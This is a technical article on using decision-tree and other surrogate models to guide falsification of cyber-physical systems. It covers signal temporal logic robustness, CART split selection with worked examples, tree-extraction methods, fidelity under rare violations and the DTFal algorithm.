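# Using decision-tree surrogate models to guide falsification of neural networks and cyber-physical systems

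## What falsification is and why surrogates are used

Falsification tests a safety-critical system by searching for a behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers apply it mainly to cyber-physical systems, such as an aircraft with its autopilot or a car with its transmission controller, in which software controls a physical process. The search may take hundreds of simulations or more, and each can be slow. Several research groups therefore use a surrogate model, which imitates the system but is faster to run or easier to read. They fit the surrogate to a sample of the system's behaviour and use it to choose which simulations to run next.

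A decision tree is one such surrogate. It divides the input space into boxes and predicts how close the system will come to a violation in each one, so an engineer can read off the conditions that look dangerous and test the real system there. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool built partly around this idea. FlexiFal also has a second method, which uses a neural network as the surrogate and searches it with algorithms designed to make neural networks fail.

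### Systems, runs and inputs

A common test case is the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a benchmark. The autopilot has to pull the aircraft out of a dive in time. The paper describes the autopilot's outer loop as a set of finite-state machines that switch from one stage of a manoeuvre to the next when continuous quantities meet certain conditions. Cyber-physical systems typically combine discrete switching and continuous motion in this way, which is why much of the literature calls them hybrid systems.

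*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers the yearly competition of falsification tools, describes the version in use today. The model has 16 continuous variables and piecewise nonlinear differential equations. A tester chooses only the aircraft's starting roll (36° to 51°), pitch (−72° to −63°) and yaw (−67.5° to −22.5°), so every run begins in a steep, banked dive. The requirement is that altitude stays above 0 for 15 seconds.

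Mathematically, the system is a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes an initial state $x_0$ and an input signal $u$ and returns a run, also called a trajectory. A run gives the value of every variable at every moment from 0 to some time horizon $T$. Most falsification tools treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and the runs it returns, not its equations. Kundu and colleagues also assume that the system is deterministic, so the same $x_0$ and $u$ always give the same run.

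The F-16 benchmark has no input signal, because nobody touches the controls once the run has started. A car's throttle and brake, by contrast, change continuously, and a continuous signal has infinitely many values, so a search cannot try them one by one. Tools usually divide the time horizon into $k$ equal intervals and hold each input constant within an interval, so $k \times m$ numbers describe the whole signal for $m$ inputs. Other tools set the values at a few control points and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake on a car model, so each candidate input is a point in a ten-dimensional box.

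A small $k$ keeps the search manageable by limiting the number of dimensions it has to cover, but the signals follow real driving less closely, and the search misses any failure that only a faster-changing signal would trigger.

### Stating a requirement and measuring the margin

Requirements need a language that a program can evaluate. Most tools use signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas start from atomic conditions such as "altitude > 0" and combine them with "not", "and" and three operators about time:

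- **always**, written $\square_{[a,b]}\varphi$: the condition $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now;
- **eventually**, written $\lozenge_{[a,b]}\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that window;
- **until**, written $\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ comes true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that moment.

The F-16 requirement is $\square_{[0,15]}(\text{altitude} > 0)$. *Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, 2020) gives a requirement for cars, $\square_{[0,30]}(\text{gear} = 4 \rightarrow \text{speed} > 35)$, because driving slowly in a high gear damages components.

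The robustness value, written $\rho$, is a single number that measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it. This gives a search more guidance than a true-or-false verdict. For example, an aircraft that clears the ground by 3,000 feet and one that clears it by 3 feet both satisfy the requirement, but the second has a lower robustness value and is the better place to look for a crash. According to *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), the introduction of such values for a logic closely related to STL led to the idea of falsifying by optimisation.

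The value follows the structure of the formula. For a run $x$ at time $t$:

$$\rho(x > c,\ t) = x(t) - c$$

$$\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) = -\rho(\varphi,\ t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\ t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\square_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

$$\rho(\lozenge_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

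An atomic condition has a value equal to its margin. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' values because both parts must hold, and "always" takes the minimum over time because its condition must hold at every moment. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. For "until", each candidate moment $t'$ gets the smaller of $\rho(\varphi_2, t')$ and the lowest value of $\rho(\varphi_1)$ before $t'$. The value of "until" is the maximum of these results over all $t'$.

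Here is a short run with invented numbers, in which the aircraft dives, levels off and climbs away.

| Time (s) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (ft) | 3,600 | 1,900 | 700 | 250 | 750 |
| Climb rate (ft/s) | −450 | −400 | −200 | −20 | 350 |

For "altitude > 0", the margin at each point is the altitude. The minimum is 250, so the F-16 requirement has a robustness value of 250 on this run, and its negation has −250. A second requirement is that the climb rate eventually exceeds 200. Its margins are −650, −600, −400, −220 and 150, so its robustness value is the maximum, 150. Requiring both gives min(250, 150) = 150. "Altitude stays above 0 until the climb rate exceeds 200" also gives 150, because the climb rate has a positive margin only at the last time point, where it is 150, and the lowest earlier altitude, 250, is larger than that. If the altitude at second 12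 had been −30, the F-16 requirement would have had a robustness value of −30, and the run would have violated it.

Sampling and values of exactly zero can both cause trouble in this calculation. The aircraft is still sinking at second 12, so its true lowest point is slightly under 250 and the margin calculated from five samples is too large. The competition's models use a step of 0.01 seconds, but Khandait and colleagues still could not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that uses coarser samples and ignores part of what happens between them. Kundu and colleagues count a value of exactly zero as satisfied, while Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, draw a conclusion only from a strictly positive or strictly negative value. In practice, tools stop at the first negative value.

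### What a failed search leaves open

Falsification searches for a run of the real system that violates the requirement, while verification tries to prove that no such run exists. The violating run's initial state and input signal form a counterexample that anyone with the simulator can replay.

A proof is better than falsification when one can be obtained. But for hybrid systems the verification problem is usually undecidable, even for fairly simple models. Zhang adds that methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and that many products contain components whose suppliers keep the internals secret. Falsification requires only the ability to run the system.

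A failed search does not prove that the system meets its requirement. It shows only that the method, with its budget and its way of dividing up the inputs, did not find a counterexample. One requirement in the competition's car benchmark is that speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In the 2026 results, random search found no counterexample in any of ten trials, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, used the same input format and found a counterexample in all ten of its trials, after about 31 simulations on average.

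Even a failure with statistics attached can mislead. On the F-16 requirement a method called Part-X, which estimates what share of the inputs lead to a violation, found none in ten trials and reported bounds of 0 and 0 at 95% confidence. Four other entries in the same competition each reported ten successes out of ten. (The organisers' checking software does not yet support the F-16 model, so those successes rest on the teams' own reports.)

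Engineers gain some confidence in a model when a search finds no violation. Zhang describes engineers at Toyota who tested a fuel-control model against a list of requirements, found no violation in most cases, and concluded that their hand-made model was of reasonable quality. That seems a fair use of the evidence as long as nobody mistakes it for a proof, though how much confidence it justifies depends on how good the search was.

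### Lowering the robustness value run by run

With a number attached to every run, falsification turns into an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x_0,\ u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathcal{M}(x_0, u),\ 0\big)$$

Any input with a negative robustness value is a counterexample. In the standard search loop, an optimiser proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes its robustness value. The optimiser then uses all the inputs and values so far to propose the next input. The loop ends when a value is negative or the budget runs out.

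Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give two inputs for the same car and speed limit that show what information the optimiser can use. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and a robustness value of about +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, which is too late to count. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2 at second 20, for a value of about −0.21, so this input is a counterexample. A true-or-false test would give the first input the same result as any gentle drive, while its robustness value shows it is a near miss worth varying.

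Zhang's run of the tool Breach on the gear-4 requirement is a typical success. The best value so far fell gradually, reaching about −0.2 after 204 simulations and 53 seconds.

The nested minima and maxima make the robustness value a non-smooth, non-convex function of the input, and the system's dynamics make this worse. An optimiser that only moves to lower values can get stuck in a local minimum, where every nearby input is safer and the failure lies elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common choice, sometimes accepts a worse input to escape. Every tool has to divide its search between regions where values are already low and regions it has not visited.

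A different trouble comes from the formula itself. In the F-16 example above, the calculation compared 250 feet with 150 feet per second and took the smaller number, as though the two were the same kind of thing. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm):

$$\rho = \min_{t \in [0,30]}\ \max\big(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\ \text{speed}(t) - 20\big)$$

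Suppose the engine turns at 2,500 rpm and the car's speed is 15. The two terms are 1,500 and −5, so the maximum is 1,500. Braking to 10 or accelerating to 60 leaves the maximum at 1,500 because the engine term masks the speed term. The maximum gives the optimiser no indication that low speed is one of the two conditions it must meet. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would multiply the first term by 60 and worsen the masking, even though the car's behaviour would be the same.

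This problem is common because many industrial requirements have the form "whenever this happens, that must follow", which puts an "or" at the centre of the formula. Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as multiplication and addition, does not solve it. Their method keeps the two parts separate and uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing effort among options of unknown value, to choose which part to attack next. A surrogate fitted to the robustness value of the whole formula also inherits the masking, because it is fitted to reproduce the masked value.

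### Why fit a surrogate, and how the loop goes

The Breach run above took about a quarter of a second per simulation, which is fast enough that there is little reason to limit the number of simulations. But some industrial models take hours for a single simulation, and ARIsTEO, a surrogate-based tool in the competition, was designed for those models. At one hour per run, the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations would take about two months. A surrogate that runs in a fraction of a second lets the search try thousands of candidates and use the slow simulator only for the promising ones.

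The other reason is that the system is a black box. A simulator that only returns runs provides no gradient for a search to follow and no explanation of why one input came closer to failure than another. A surrogate can supply either, depending on its type. A neural network is differentiable, so it gives the search a gradient. A decision tree provides an explanation because people can read its rules, and Kundu and colleagues add that building one takes comparatively little computation. Bayesian optimisation, which Zhang counts among the established methods, uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate. This statistical model predicts a range of likely robustness values for each untried input, and the search tries the inputs where low values look likely.

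Whatever the surrogate, most of these tools share one loop:

1. **Sample.** Run the real system on a set of inputs, often random ones, and record what happens.
2. **Fit.** Train the surrogate on those records.
3. **Search.** Look for an input, or a region of inputs, where the surrogate predicts a violation.
4. **Check.** Run the real system there. If the robustness value is negative, the search has succeeded.
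5. **Refit.** Otherwise add the new runs to the records, train again and go back to step 3.

Surrogates differ in what they predict. In FlexiFal, the neural network predicts the system's state at a given time, so one network can serve several requirements. The decision tree predicts the robustness value directly. This is easier to fit because it is a single number per run, but each new requirement needs new robustness values and a new tree.

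Step 4 is needed because surrogates are wrong on some inputs. An input that violates the requirement on the surrogate but not on the real system is a spurious counterexample. It uses up a simulation without falsifying the real system, but it shows where the surrogate needs correcting. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal's tree method add such runs to the training data. FlexiFal's neural-network method leaves its network unchanged and removes the input from the search.

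Because of this check, a counterexample found with a surrogate is as valid as one found without. The opposite error, where the surrogate predicts safety but the real system would fail, is harder to deal with. Step 3 sends no simulations there, so step 4 cannot expose the mistake. Later rounds may correct it if new runs happen to land nearby, but nothing in the loop guarantees that they will. Kundu and colleagues describe building a faithful surrogate as the primary challenge of their framework. A tree's faithfulness depends on where its cuts are placed and how many runs are available to place them.

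## Fitting a decision tree to a black-box system

The training data for a tree surrogate form a table with one row per simulated run. In FlexiFal, Kundu and colleagues record each run's initial state, the values of its input signal, and its robustness value. The tree predicts the robustness value from the other columns.

The tree is fitted with CART, which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone set out in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). The Python library scikit-learn implements the algorithm.

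### How CART chooses its splits

CART starts with all the runs in one group, the root of the tree. It splits them with a test of the form "input $j$ is at most $t$", which sends some runs to a left branch and the rest to a right branch. All thresholds between two neighbouring values of an input give the same split, so CART needs to try only one of them. With $n$ runs and $d$ inputs, there are at most $d(n-1)$ candidate splits, and CART scores them all.

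For a tree that predicts a number, the score is the reduction in variance. Let a group $S$ contain $n$ runs with robustness values $\rho_i$ and mean $\bar\rho$. Then

$$\text{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (\rho_i - \bar\rho)^2$$

$$\Delta(j,t) = \text{Var}(S) - \frac{n_L}{n}\text{Var}(S_L) - \frac{n_R}{n}\text{Var}(S_R) = \frac{n_L\, n_R}{n^2}\,(\bar\rho_L - \bar\rho_R)^2$$

where $L$ and $R$ mark the two branches. The last form is easier to compute by hand. It also shows that a high score needs two sizeable groups with means far apart.

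CART takes the split with the largest $\Delta$ and repeats the procedure inside each branch. It is called greedy because it never revises an earlier split. When a stopping rule applies, the group becomes a leaf, and the leaf's prediction is the mean robustness of its runs.

Common stopping rules limit the depth or set a minimum number of runs per leaf or a minimum $\Delta$. Kundu and colleagues use scikit-learn's defaults, which keep splitting until each leaf holds a single run or runs with identical values. A minimum $\Delta$ can stop the tree too early. For example, a run might fail only when exactly one of two inputs is high. A cut on either input alone may then leave both branches with the same mean, so $\Delta$ is zero, even though a second cut would separate the failures perfectly.

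### One split by hand

Here are six invented runs of a car that must keep its speed below 120. Throttle and brake stay constant during each run, and the robustness value is 120 minus the top speed.

| Run | Throttle (%) | Brake (%) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 56 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 14 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | −6 |
| 6 | 90 | 60 | 16 |

There are five places to cut each input:

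| Throttle at most | $\Delta$ | Brake at most | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 245 | 5 | 88.2 |
| 40 | 392 | 25 | 50 |
| 60 | 729 | 45 | 25 |
| 75 | 450 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 85 | 72.2 | 65 | 125 |

The best cut is at a throttle of 60. It leaves runs 1 to 3 on the left with a mean of 62 and runs 4 to 6 on the right with a mean of 8, so $\Delta = \frac{3 \times 3}{36}(62-8)^2 = 729$.

If the tree stopped here, it would predict 8, a safe value, for every high-throttle input, even though one of the three runs in that leaf broke the speed limit. A leaf's mean can hide a violation whenever the leaf also contains comfortably safe runs.

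Inside the right-hand group, the best cut is at a brake value of 30. It separates run 5, with a value of −6, from the other two runs, which have a mean of 15, so $\Delta = \frac{1 \times 2}{9}(21)^2 = 98$. The best throttle cut in this group gives only $\Delta = 32$. The tree now has a leaf for "throttle above 60 and brake at most 30" that predicts −6. Kundu and colleagues call a leaf with a negative prediction a falsifying leaf, and a search would run its next simulations in that box.

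The edges of the box are guesses. Any throttle limit between 50 and 70 and any brake limit between 10 and 50 would fit the data equally well, and CART takes the midpoints. Locating the edges more accurately requires more runs in those gaps.

### Where the training runs come from

Kundu and colleagues generate each training run by picking a random initial state and, for each interval of each input signal, a random value from the allowed range. This is a reasonable start when nobody knows where the failures are, but the number of runs in each group falls quickly as the tree grows. If every split halves its group, 1,000 runs shrink to about eight per group after seven levels. Even before any split, a region that covers 0.32% of the inputs gets only about three of the 1,000 runs.

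If the black box is still available, it can label new inputs in regions where the tree has too little data. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) did this for neural networks with an algorithm called TREPAN. When too few training examples reached a node, TREPAN generated new inputs that satisfied every condition on the path to that node and ran the network to label them. At each step, it expanded the node with the highest product of the share of inputs that reach it and the share of those for which the tree and network give different outputs.

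In the same year, Breiman and Shang proposed "born-again" trees, which also use new labels from the original model. Their method drew inputs from the whole input space and threw away those outside a node's box, so deep nodes, whose boxes are small, still got few new points.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, removed that obstacle by sampling inside the box directly. They describe the typical inputs with a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions in which the inputs vary independently within each component. A path in the tree confines each input $x_i$ to an interval $[s_i, t_i]$. Component $j$ of the mixture, whose original weight is $w_j$, then gets a new weight proportional to

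$$w_j \times p_{j1} \times p_{j2} \times \cdots \times p_{jd}$$

where $p_{ji}$ is the probability that a draw from component $j$ puts input $i$ inside its interval. The algorithm picks a component by these weights, draws each input from that component's Gaussian cut off at $s_i$ and $t_i$, and runs the black box to get the label. Every split can therefore rest on the same number of fresh samples, however deep it is. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as this number grows, the tree converges to the one that the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree need not be the best possible one, because the procedure is still greedy.

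The extracted trees matched the black box more closely than CART trees did on all 12 comparison problems. For a controller that swings up a pendulum, the mean squared error was 0.56, against 1.66 for CART. The gap was smaller for a controller in the "mountain car" problem, where agreement was 81.3% against 78.6%. CART works from a fixed training set, here between 97 and 569 samples, so the comparison mostly measures the value of extra labels from the black box.

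Labeling samples is quick when the black box is a classifier and slow when it is a simulator. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples per split for a model that predicts diabetes risk. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 splits, so it needs at least 15,000 labels. At one hour per simulation, that is about 20 months of computing. A falsification tool also has less reason to spread its queries over the whole tree, since it only needs accuracy where failures are likely. Because failures may lie among unusual inputs, uniform sampling within the allowed ranges suits the tool better than concentrating on typical inputs, and it makes the mixture of Gaussians unnecessary.

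*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to reconstruct a decision tree or tree ensemble using only queries, so that the copy matches the original on every input. The queries must be powerful enough to return the nearest input, within a given box, for which the model gives a different output. The algorithm makes this query from the centre of a box, splits the box at the point returned, and repeats the process on the pieces until none contains two different outputs. The number of queries can grow with the product of the numbers of cut points per input variable, so ten variables with four cut points each could require on the order of a million.

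This method does not work for falsification, because the physical system is not a tree and the method relies on a query that would already solve the problem. If a tester could ask for the nearest input whose verdict differs from that of a safe run, the first answer would be a counterexample.

### Sampling where a controller goes

A controller is harder to copy because its outputs affect its later inputs. A tree trained on recorded data may make a small mistake that moves the system into a state the controller never visited, where the tree has no training data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER to address this problem. VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records the states it reaches, and runs the original controller on them to get the correct actions. It then adds these examples to the training data,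 fits a new tree, and repeats the process.

VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly. The weight of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward that the original controller expects from $s$ onwards and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if it first takes action $a$. In a state where every action leads to about the same result, the weight is near zero, and the tree can afford to be wrong.

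A VIPER tree maps states to actions, so it describes the controller but does not predict when the whole system will fail. Trees of this kind can still expose defects. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 15-node tree from a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The tree tested the cart's position along the track, which should not affect the controller's action. They think this happened because training always started from a similar place, and they warn that the controller may do badly elsewhere. A tester could therefore try starting the cart at other positions.

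### Converting a network into a tree exactly

A tree fitted to sampled inputs and outputs usually only approximates the black box. A neural network with known weights and ReLU activations, however, can be converted into a tree exactly. Each hidden neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on ($z > 0$), the whole network is a single linear function.

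Take an invented network with two inputs between 0 and 2 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = 3 - 2h_1 - h_2$$

The equivalent tree first tests whether $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and then whether $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. If both hold, $y = 4 - 3x_1 + x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, this gives −2, the same as the network's output. Each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a mean, and linear programming can find the formula's lowest value within the leaf's region.

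The tree can become very large because it has a level for every hidden neuron, and $H$ neurons can produce up to $2^H$ on-off patterns. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published a conversion of this kind in 2020, and Aytekin published another in 2022. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) made the conversion more practical with RENTT, an algorithm that builds only the branches that some example in a given dataset reaches.

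RENTT produced trees of 39 to 398 nodes for networks with 12 hidden neurons, in layers of eight and four. For a forest-type classifier with 96 hidden neurons, in layers of 64 and 32, it produced a tree of 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 for each of the 581,012 examples in the dataset.

Monke and colleagues report that RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, while the 2020 algorithm's grew with a power of about 19. Extrapolating to 10,000 neurons gives RENTT a running time of about 3 to 30 minutes and memory use of about 31 to 630 gigabytes, so memory seems likely to become the limit well before running time does.

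RENTT's tree is exact only for on-off patterns that occurred in the data. A new input may need a branch that RENTT never built, and falsification searches for such inputs. Each test in the tree also involves a weighted sum of many inputs, and Monke and colleagues call the trees too complex to understand. They use them instead to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. When the network is only a surrogate for a physical system, an exact copy of the network also reproduces its errors.

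### Why fidelity misleads when violations are rare

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity. Khouna and colleagues define it as the share of examples in a dataset on which the surrogate agrees with the original:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[T(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the surrogate, $f$ is the original, and the bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The examples should not come from the tree's training data, since a tree with one run per leaf fits that data perfectly.

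Fidelity is misleading when violations are rare. One of the FlexiFal benchmarks, TT1, is a model of two tanks whose two state variables must stay out of a small rectangle for 10 seconds. Kundu and colleagues found that 0.32% of random runs violated the requirement. A tree with a single leaf marked "safe" therefore has a fidelity of 99.68%, but it is useless for falsification because it identifies no region in which to search for violations.

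A tree that marks 2% of the inputs as dangerous, including every violation, has a fidelity of 98.32% because it wrongly marks 1.68% of the inputs. This is lower than the fidelity of the useless tree. But 16% of the inputs it marks violate the requirement, so a search among them needs about six simulations on average to find a counterexample, compared with about 310 for a random search over all inputs.

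Bastani and colleagues use the $F_1$ score for problems with two classes. It combines precision, the share of marked inputs that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the tree marks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The single-leaf tree has an $F_1$ score of 0 (its precision is undefined and usually counted as 0) and the other tree scores 0.28, so $F_1$ ranks them correctly. But $F_1$ weighs recall as heavily as precision, and a search that needs only one counterexample doesn't need high recall. A tree that marks a tenth of the violations and nothing else would be ideal for such a search.

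The usual measure for trees that predict the robustness value is mean squared error, which has the same weakness. Predicting 0.02 for a run whose true value is −0.01 adds almost nothing to the squared error, even though the tree has marked a violation as safe. An error of 50 on a run with a true value of 500 adds far more but makes no difference to the search.

A more direct test is whether the surrogate helps to find counterexamples. Kundu and colleagues choose the size of their neural-network surrogates by falsification rate, the number of repeated searches that succeed. However, running this test uses up simulations.

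### Numbers instead of verdicts, weights and extra runs

The simplest remedy for rare violations is to train the tree on robustness values instead of pass-or-fail labels. If none of the sampled runs fails, every label is "pass", so no split reduces the variance and the tree remains a single leaf. The robustness values still vary across these runs, so a tree fitted to them separates the near misses from the rest.

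On ACC1, an adaptive cruise control benchmark, none of the 2,000 random runs that Kundu and colleagues used to measure its difficulty violated the requirement, but FlexiFal's tree method found a counterexample in all ten trials. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because those trials used their own training runs, some of which may have violated the requirement.

Robustness values also have a drawback. CART makes its first splits where the variance is largest, which may be among runs that are nowhere near failing. In the six-run example, the first split separated very safe runs from less safe ones, and only the second isolated the violation. Capping the robustness values before fitting would keep the tree from splitting on differences between safe runs.

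Weighting the rare runs more heavily is the standard remedy for pass-or-fail labels. Suppose each violation counts $w$ times and $p$ is the share of violations in a leaf. The leaf's majority label becomes "violation" when $wp > 1 - p$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

For TT1, weighting each violation by about 311 gives violations and safe runs the same total weight. The threshold is then 0.32%, so the tree marks every leaf in which violations are more common than average. This produces many false alarms, but each one takes only one simulation to check.

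Weights also work with robustness values, but they change what a prediction means. If run 5 in the example counts six times, the mean of the three high-throttle runs falls from 8 to −0.75, and their leaf becomes a falsifying leaf without a second split. The weighted mean then serves as a warning flag and no longer estimates the robustness value of an average run in that leaf.

Copying the rare runs has the same effect as weighting them, and neither adds information. If the sample contains three violations, the tree is fitted to only three points in the failing region, whatever their weight. New simulations add information, particularly in the region that the tree already marks. In the TT1 example, 50 runs in the marked 2% of the inputs would yield about eight violations on average, while 50 runs over the whole input space would most likely yield none.

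### Depth and readability

A tree of depth $d$ can have $2^d$ leaves, so a tree deep enough to fit a complicated system may be far too large to read. Bastani and colleagues tested readability on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student answered questions about a 31-node tree and a shorter list of if-then rules, both approximating the diabetes model. On a question about patients who take arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. The study did not try much larger trees, so it does not show how large a tree can be before it becomes unreadable.

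For falsification, an engineer can ignore the safe leaves and read only the paths to the falsifying ones. Bastani and colleagues point out that a long path can be simplified by merging repeated conditions on the same input. For example, "at most 7.5" and "at most 4.2" together mean "at most 4.2". Each input therefore has at most one lower and one upper limit, however deep the tree is, so a path over ten inputs has at most 20 limits.

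Limiting the tree's depth or pruning it after fitting keeps the whole tree small. CART's pruning method minimises the tree's mean squared error plus a penalty $\alpha$ for every leaf. In the six-run example, undoing the brake split removes one leaf and raises the error by $\frac{3}{6} \times 98 = 49$, while the throttle split reduces the error by 729. An $\alpha$ between 49 and 729 would therefore remove the brake split and keep the throttle split. The pruned tree would still distinguish safe from very safe, but it would lose its only falsifying leaf. For falsification, it seems better to fit a large tree and shorten the explanations afterwards.

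### Instability

Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, because a different split near the root changes every group below it. Suppose run 5 in the example had used a throttle of 95 instead of 80. Within the high-throttle group, "throttle above 92.5" and "brake at most 30" would then both isolate the violation, each with a $\Delta$ of 98. Scikit-learn breaks such ties at random, so the tree could associate the violation with either extreme throttle or weak braking, and the next simulations would run in a different box in each case.

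Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same test at the same position. With 2,000 samples per split, their trees agreed on 52% of the nodes and born-again trees on 22%. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%, so a third of the tests in their trees still differed. Most of the inputs in that model appear to be yes-or-no facts about diagnoses and medication. With continuous inputs, two trees would rarely choose the same threshold, so agreement would be lower.

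Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, makes the predictions more stable, but a prediction can no longer be read from a single path. A compromise is to fit several trees to random subsamples of the runs and trust only the regions that most of the trees mark.

Instability in the tree is a bigger problem for explaining failures than for finding them. A search can tolerate it because the simulator checks every suggested input, and different trees may even lead to different failures. But an engineer who uses the tree to understand why the system fails may get an explanation that depends on a few accidental samples.

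### One input at a time

Each CART test involves a single input, so every region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Many real boundaries are diagonal. A car's top speed, for example, depends on throttle and brake together. Suppose a run fails whenever $x_1 > x_2$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. A single diagonal cut would separate failing runs from passing ones. A tree that divides the square into $k$ equal vertical strips and cuts each strip once, at the best height, misclassifies $\frac{1}{4k}$ of the inputs. Reducing this error to 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves.

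The problem is worse for input signals. If the car exceeds the limit only when the throttle is high in all seven intervals, the tree needs a cut for each interval. If each cut halves the data, fewer than 1% of the runs remain after the seventh.

Tests on weighted sums of inputs, as in RENTT, let the tree cut diagonally instead of in a staircase, but they are harder to optimise and read. TREPAN used a milder extension, tests of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which would suit a car that fails when the throttle is high in at least five of seven intervals. Adding columns to the training data, such as the average throttle or the difference between throttle and brake, also lets the tree make a diagonal cut, using an ordinary test. The tree stays readable, but someone has to guess the useful combinations in advance.

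Diagonal boundaries reduce a tree's fidelity more than they hinder falsification, because a search does not need the whole boundary. Suppose a run fails when $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$. The failing region is a triangle in one corner of the unit square, and a tree would need many leaves to approximate its diagonal side closely. But two cuts are enough to define the box where $x_1$ is above 0.75 and $x_2$ is below 0.25. This box lies entirely inside the triangle and covers half of it, so every simulation in the box gives a counterexample.

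## DTFal: searching where the tree predicts a violation

DTFal, the tree-guided method in FlexiFal, simulates the real system in the boxes where a decision tree makes its most dangerous predictions. Kundu and colleagues offer it as an alternative to their network-based method, NNFal. DTFal accepts any STL requirement, while NNFal accepts only reachability specifications, which require that no input in a given set produces an output in a given unsafe set.

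### The algorithm

The user provides a simulator, the allowed ranges of the initial state and the input signal, and an STL requirement. The user also sets four numbers: the size $N$ of the first sample, the number $R$ of simulations per leaf, how many times DTFal may refit the tree, and how many counterexamples it should find. DTFal then works as follows:

1. Simulate $N$ random runs. The tool Breach computes the robustness value of each one.
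2. Fit a regression tree to these runs.
3. Collect all falsifying leaves. If there are none, take the leaf whose prediction is nearest zero, or all such leaves if several tie.
4. For one of these leaves, walk back to the root and join the conditions along the way with "and". The result is the path explanation, which describes a box of inputs.
5. Draw $R$ random inputs from that box, simulate the real system on each, and count the violations.
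6. Stop if there are now enough counterexamples. Otherwise add the $R$ runs to the data and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next leaf.
7. When no leaves remain, refit the tree to all the runs so far and return to step 3. If the allowed refits have run out, report failure.

DTFal can run up to $R$ simulations in each leaf, so a tree with ten falsifying leaves can use $10R$ simulations before the first refit. The published pseudocode doesn't specify the order in which to visit the leaves, so DTFal may search a leaf that predicts −0.001 before one that predicts −50. Sorting the leaves by prediction would be an easy improvement, although the leaf with the lowest prediction may not have the highest share of violations.

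Taken literally, the pseudocode requires at least $N + R$ simulations to return a single counterexample. The counter starts at zero after step 1, so a violation among the first $N$ runs is not counted and does not stop the search. DTFal also checks the counter only after all $R$ runs in a box, even if the first of them violates the requirement.

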